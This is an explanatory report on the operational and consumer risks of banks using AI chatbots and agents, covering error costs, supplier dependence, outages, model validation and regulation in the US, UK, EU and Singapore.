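Suppose a bank's chatbot gives 10,000 customers a year a false answer that costs each of them £60, or £600,000 in total. If 40% notice, a quarter of those complain, and 80% of the complaints succeed, 800 customers get their money back. If the bank also pays each of those 800 customers £50 for inconvenience and spends £100 handling each of the 1,000 complaints, the errors cost it £188,000. The other 9,200 customers lose £552,000 between them.

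If preventing the errors costs £250,000 a year, the bank saves money by leaving the chatbot as it is, even though prevention costs less than half of what customers lose. In the example, prevention becomes worthwhile for the bank, even without a fine, once the chance that a regulator will make it repay everyone exceeds about 11%.

These rates are invented, and banks do not publish the real ones. But the customers who most need help may be among the least likely to ask for it. *Vulnerable customers*, by Asthana and Lovegrove, cites an FCA review in which 58% of vulnerable customers did not tell financial firms about their circumstances. In the same review, 44% of vulnerable customers had had a negative experience with a firm, against 33% of customers generally.

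More of the 4,000 who noticed the error might complain if they use a chatbot to turn a confused account of events into a clear letter. But Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* warns that these letters can cite laws that don't exist. Bank staff would have to check the legal claims, which would use up some of the time AI saves them elsewhere.

AI errors are often easier to trace than human ones. If a chatbot repeats a false sentence, the bank can search its transcripts for it, provided it kept them, whereas it may never find all the customers affected when 50 call handlers each misremember a deadline differently. Under the Consumer Duty, a British bank that finds it has caused foreseeable harm must take appropriate steps to put it right, which can mean paying customers who never complained.

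Banks can also look for errors before customers report them. The Lending Standards Board's *Customer Outcomes in Digital Communication Journeys* (2025) used mystery shoppers, who pose as customers, for 190 webchat conversations with ten banks and lenders. It mainly assessed the quality of the experience, but a bank could give shoppers questions with known answers and count how often the bot is wrong.

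The bank could then subtract the estimated harm from the savings it reports. If the chatbot in the example saves £400,000 a year in staff time, deducting the £188,000 leaves a gain of £212,000. If the bank repaid all 10,000 customers, the refunds alone would turn the saving into a loss of £200,000.

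## Dependence on AI suppliers, outages and what supervisors require

AI can also harm a bank when it stops working. When a bank first tries a tool that drafts dispute letters, employees can write the letters themselves if it fails. Two years later, the bank may have cut those employees' jobs, and the tool may depend on companies the bank has no contract with. Supervisors already have rules for failures of this kind, but their rules for language models are less settled than those for older models.

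### How a tool becomes a dependency

Suppose the disputes team uses an AI agent to sort new cases, fetch the evidence and draft chargebacks. A software company sells the agent to the bank. The agent sends each request to another company's language model, which runs in a cloud provider's data centres. The team's work stops if any of the three fails.

An AI agent needs its own software, the cloud and the model to be working at the same time. If the software and the cloud are each up 99.9% of the time, the model is up 99.5% of the time, and they fail independently, the agent is up 0.999 × 0.995 × 0.999, or about 99.3%, of the time. It is then down for about 61 hours a year, compared with about 9 for the cloud alone.

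The bank could switch to a second language model when the first fails. If the second is equally reliable and fails independently of the first, the downtime drops to about 18 hours. Nearly all of the remaining downtime comes from the software and the cloud, which both models share. The bank has to test the second model in advance, because instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another.

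### A model that changes or disappears

A model can get worse at a bank's task without any outage. Suppliers regularly replace old versions, and a new version that is better on average may still be worse at telling card theft from a subscription the customer forgot. Suppose an AI agent sorts 1,000 disputes a day and the new version gets 3% of them wrong instead of 2%. If reviewers check 50 cases a day, after 20 working days they will have found about 30 errors, compared with about 20 under the old version. That difference is barely enough to rule out chance, and by then the agent will have made about 200 more errors than the old version would have.

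The bank could instead run both versions on 2,000 old disputes before it switches. The new version would make about 60 errors and the old one 40, so the bank could see the problem within a day. But this test would not catch a later drop in quality. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three infrastructure faults had intermittently made its Claude models' answers worse over the previous weeks. A bank needs to keep running its test cases to catch such problems.

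A supplier can also withdraw a model, go bankrupt or lose permission to sell it. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that American regulators are asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed AI. A bank that uses such AI could need a replacement quickly if the government restricted it. A bank that runs an openly published model on its own computers is safer from withdrawal, but it has to maintain the model and the hardware itself.

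### Going back to manual work

Suppose a bank had 100 employees who each settled 10 disputes a day. With the AI agent, 40 employees settle 25 each, so the bank still settles 1,000 a day, and the other 60 employees have left. Then the agent fails for five working days. Half of the remaining employees joined after the agent arrived and can settle only five disputes a day by hand, while the others still manage 10. The team settles 300 disputes a day instead of 1,000, which leaves a backlog of 3,500 by the end of the outage.

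Once the agent works again, the team can close 1,000 cases a day, the same number that arrive. If overtime raises that by 10%, clearing the backlog takes another 35 working days. A one-week failure therefore causes delays for about two months.

The bank could not quickly rehire the people who left, because many would have other jobs and it may have changed its procedures or removed the screens they used. If it had kept another 10 experienced employees, it would have closed 400 cases a day during the failure and 1,250 afterwards, and cleared the backlog in 12 working days. But it would have given up a sixth of the job savings.

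Having staff regularly practise working by hand costs less. If two of the 40 employees do this each day, in rotation, everyone practises about once a month. The team would close roughly 30 fewer cases a day, which one or two extra employees could make up. The practice would also help staff notice the agent's mistakes.

The harm from a backlog depends on which cases wait. A chargeback for missing goods can usually wait a few weeks, but British banks must normally refund unauthorised payments by the end of the next business day. If 200 of the 1,000 daily cases are unauthorised payments, the team can settle them all by hand, since it has capacity for 300. The bank still needs a way to identify those 200 without the agent.

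### When many banks share a supplier

Suppose ten banks each run their own system, and each system fails on four random days a year. They all move to a shared supplier whose system fails on only one day a year. Each bank now has three fewer bad days, but all ten fail on the same day, so customers can no longer pay from an account at another of these banks, as they often could before. The move is sensible for each bank, but it makes a failure of the whole banking system more likely.

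Banks can also all make the same mistake at once, even without an outage. If they all use one model to check documents, a fraudster who finds a forged payslip that the model accepts can use it at every bank.

The danger depends on how long each process can wait and what the bank can use instead. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Process that uses a language model | Time before serious harm | Substitute |
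|---|---|---|
| Approving or blocking card payments | Seconds | Older fraud models, fixed rules |
| Blocking a stolen card by voice bot | Minutes | Banking app, phone menu, call handlers |
| Checking possible sanctions matches | Hours | Staff, with the payment on hold |
| Refunding unauthorised payments | One or two days | Staff, or refunding first and investigating later |
| Opening business accounts | Days | Staff |
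| Writing software | Weeks, except for urgent repairs | Engineers |

Banks do not yet seem to rely on language models for the fastest of these. The banks in the ECB's 2025 workshops did not use generative AI to detect fraud, and very few British firms had agents that acted largely on their own. If a major language model failed today, it would probably cause long queues and backlogs rather than a halt in payments. That could change as banks let agents do more.

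A cloud failure would be more serious, because banks run much more than AI in the cloud. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud business disrupted online banking at Lloyds and Halifax, along with many unrelated services. Two banks that use different AI suppliers may still depend on the same cloud provider.

The Bank of England's 2024 survey gives some evidence that firms rely on the same few AI suppliers. The three most commonly named suppliers made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms listed, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. One supplier's failure could therefore affect many firms at once, but the figures don't measure how much damage it would do. The survey counted how often firms named a supplier, not which processes would stop without it, so a bank that uses a model to shorten emails counts the same as one that uses it to handle fraud claims.

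### The outages of November 2026

A series of outages in mid-November raised suspicions about AI. According to Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), they hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for its online banking problems. Microsoft partly blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it began installing in the summer, and said AI was not the cause. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. The article's 29 November update, by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, still reported no link.

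AI may have contributed indirectly. The Associated Press explains that AI tools are finding new security flaws, that organisations are racing to repair them before hackers can use them, and that hurried repairs can cause other faults. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such repairs.

Suppose a bank installs 50 software repairs a month and 1% of them cause a fault, which is one fault every two months. If the number of repairs doubles and hurried testing raises the failure rate to 2%, faults rise fourfold to two a month. Delaying repairs would leave the flaws open to attackers, so the bank needs faster testing as well as faster repairs.

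AI played a more direct part in an attack on South Korean banks. Anand and colleagues report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, a person in China probably hacked the banks using a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code. The case is evidence of what attackers can do with AI, not of a failure in the banks' own AI tools.

Outsiders would struggle to identify an outage caused by AI-written code, because a bank that announces "a software bug" may not say whether AI wrote the faulty code. A lack of known cases would therefore be weak evidence that such outages are rare. Banks could find out by labelling AI-written changes and comparing how often they cause incidents with how often other changes do.

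### Validating models

Validation means testing whether a model does its job and where it fails. People who did not build the model usually do this testing. For a fraud model, they can check its scores against which payments later turned out to be fraudulent.

American regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk management in April 2026. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which it issued with two other agencies, banks generally validate a model before first using it and monitor it afterwards, even if the supplier keeps its code secret. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, though supervisors can still act if poor control of models makes a bank unsafe.

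The agencies left generative AI and AI agents out of the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers the model that scored the £60 payment but not an agent that drafts the chargeback. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that general risk-management expectations still apply to such tools. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use generative AI and agents.

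In November the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for these tools, which the agency calls "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The framework ranks uses by what could go wrong rather than by how advanced the technology is (OCC, 2026). For example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

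The OCC's framework is for examiners and creates no new requirements for banks. But as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes, it shows banks what examiners may consider. A bank would be wise to prepare to answer questions about testing, suppliers and what happens when an AI agent fails.

### Preparing for outages and supplier failures

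The European Union has the most detailed binding rules on technology failures. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 and covers AI services along with other technology. Banks must keep a register of their technology contracts, test their systems and have a plan for leaving any supplier that supports a critical function. They must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major and within 24 hours of discovering it.

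DORA also lets EU authorities oversee critical suppliers directly. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on that first list, but banks can buy language models through the cloud companies on it.

British banks have had to meet a similar test since March 2025. They set a limit on how long each important service can be down, and must be able to stay within it in a severe but plausible disruption. If the disputes team's limit is two days, the bank must be able to restore the service in that time even if the AI supplier is still down.

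Britain also has a regime for critical third parties, meaning suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Its rules took effect in January 2025, but they apply only to suppliers that the Treasury designates. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Treasury for not having designated any and called on it to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

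In the United States, banks must tell regulators about a serious breach within 36 hours, according to *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026). In September, federal agencies proposed new guidance on managing suppliers (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

### Naming managers and keeping records

If an AI agent fails, someone needs the authority to switch it off and move staff to manual work. Large British banks must make a senior manager responsible for their operations and technology. Under the OCC's framework, a bank may name an executive responsible for AI and an owner for each use.

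Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that make boards and senior managers responsible for AI risk. The guidelines cover all financial institutions and all types of AI. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that banks are accountable even for AI that a supplier develops and runs.

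Singapore's rules on AI oversight and risk management apply from October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle from October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed rules show MAS is ready to end unchecked AI growth* described the 2025 proposal, which set out a single twelve-month transition and called on banks to detect changes in a model's behaviour, switch the model off if necessary and validate it again after significant changes.

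For each dispute, the bank could record the model version, the documents it used, its draft and the name of the person who approved it. If a version turned out to be faulty, the bank could then find the disputes in which it was used instead of reopening every dispute from the same month.

| Rules | Status | Binding on banks? | Do they cover language models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: DORA | In force since January 2025 | Yes | Yes, as technology services |
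| UK: critical third parties | In force since January 2025, no supplier designated by January 2026 | No, they bind designated suppliers | Only if the Treasury designates the supplier |
| US: model-risk guidance | Revised in April 2026 | No | No |
| US: OCC framework for examiners | Issued in November 2026 | No | Yes |
| Singapore: AI guidelines | Issued in October 2026, apply from October 2027 and October 2028 | Not legally, but MAS expects banks to follow them | Yes |

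### Too much regulation or too little

Banks object that regulators designed validation for models that rarely change. Suppose a supplier releases a better version every six months and validation takes three months. The bank then spends half its time using the older version. If the new version fixes a security flaw, the delay makes the bank less safe.

Bankers have worried for years that rules on AI could stifle innovation. *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models*, an older article about machine learning, reported their concern that a request for information could lead to such rules. The 2026 guidance partly addresses this concern. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece in American Banker, argues that the old guidance was about the danger of using bad models, while the new guidance also recognises the danger of not using models.

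Supervisors reply that the checks should depend on the risk. The American guidance lets a bank with an urgent need use a model before validation is complete, provided it considers limits or closer monitoring. The OCC's framework suggests adapting validation to models that suppliers update continuously. Firms that responded to Singapore's consultation strongly supported a principles-based approach proportionate to risk, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026).

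The banks' objection is a good argument against a three-month review of every new version, but not against testing each version. A bank can rerun the 2,000 old disputes automatically in a day and save the full review for large changes or new uses.

Other critics think supervisors are doing too little. The Treasury Committee said the British authorities' "wait-and-see" approach risked serious harm to consumers and the financial system, and asked for stress tests based on AI failures. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that US state attorneys general wanted Congress to act after federal agencies left AI agents out of their guidance. That was in September, before the OCC issued its framework. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators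 to drop recent limits on when examiners can criticise banks.

Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, takes a middle position in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), arguing that examiners can use tools they already have. American regulators were already doing so by June, asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes a list of questions and documents that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, can now use.

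New rules take a long time to take effect. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published its proposal in November 2025, but the last parts will not apply until October 2028, and it plans to consult on further guidance for AI agents in 2027. Meanwhile, a senior executive at a large European bank told Anand and colleagues that AI could cause major damage to banks and markets within six months. The Bank of England and the ECB are already pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

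Recovery plans are a sensible priority because they work whatever caused the failure, and supervisors do not have to predict how the models will develop. Supervisors could also ask each large bank to run its main processes for a day without its usual language model. This would show which processes depend on the model and whether staff can cope without it. If many banks lost the same service when they switched off the same supplier, that would be much better evidence of concentration than a count of supplier names.

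### What compliance costs

Suppose each of the 60 jobs in the disputes team cost £40,000 a year, making the gross saving £2.4 million. If the AI agent costs £600,000 a year, testing, records and a second model cost £300,000, and keeping the ten extra experienced employees costs £400,000, the bank saves £1.1 million, less than half the gross figure.

A careful bank would spend some of the £700,000 for testing and backup even without regulation. The ten employees can also do useful work on ordinary days, such as checking the riskiest cases. But a bank that reports the £2.4 million as its saving from AI still overstates the gain. A tool that only shortens internal emails needs far fewer controls, so the bank keeps more of what it saves.

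A bank may not be able to insure against the remaining risk. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report that found significant gaps in how standard insurance policies cover losses related to generative AI.

Fixed costs use up a larger share of the savings at small banks. If testing an agent costs any bank £200,000 a year, that is about 8% of a gross saving of £2.4 million but 83% of a saving of £240,000. Small banks could share the cost. The Monetary Authority of Singapore produced a handbook on managing AI risk with help from 24 financial firms and other organisations. Banks could also share test cases, but each would still have to test the agent with its own policies and systems, and practise working without it.
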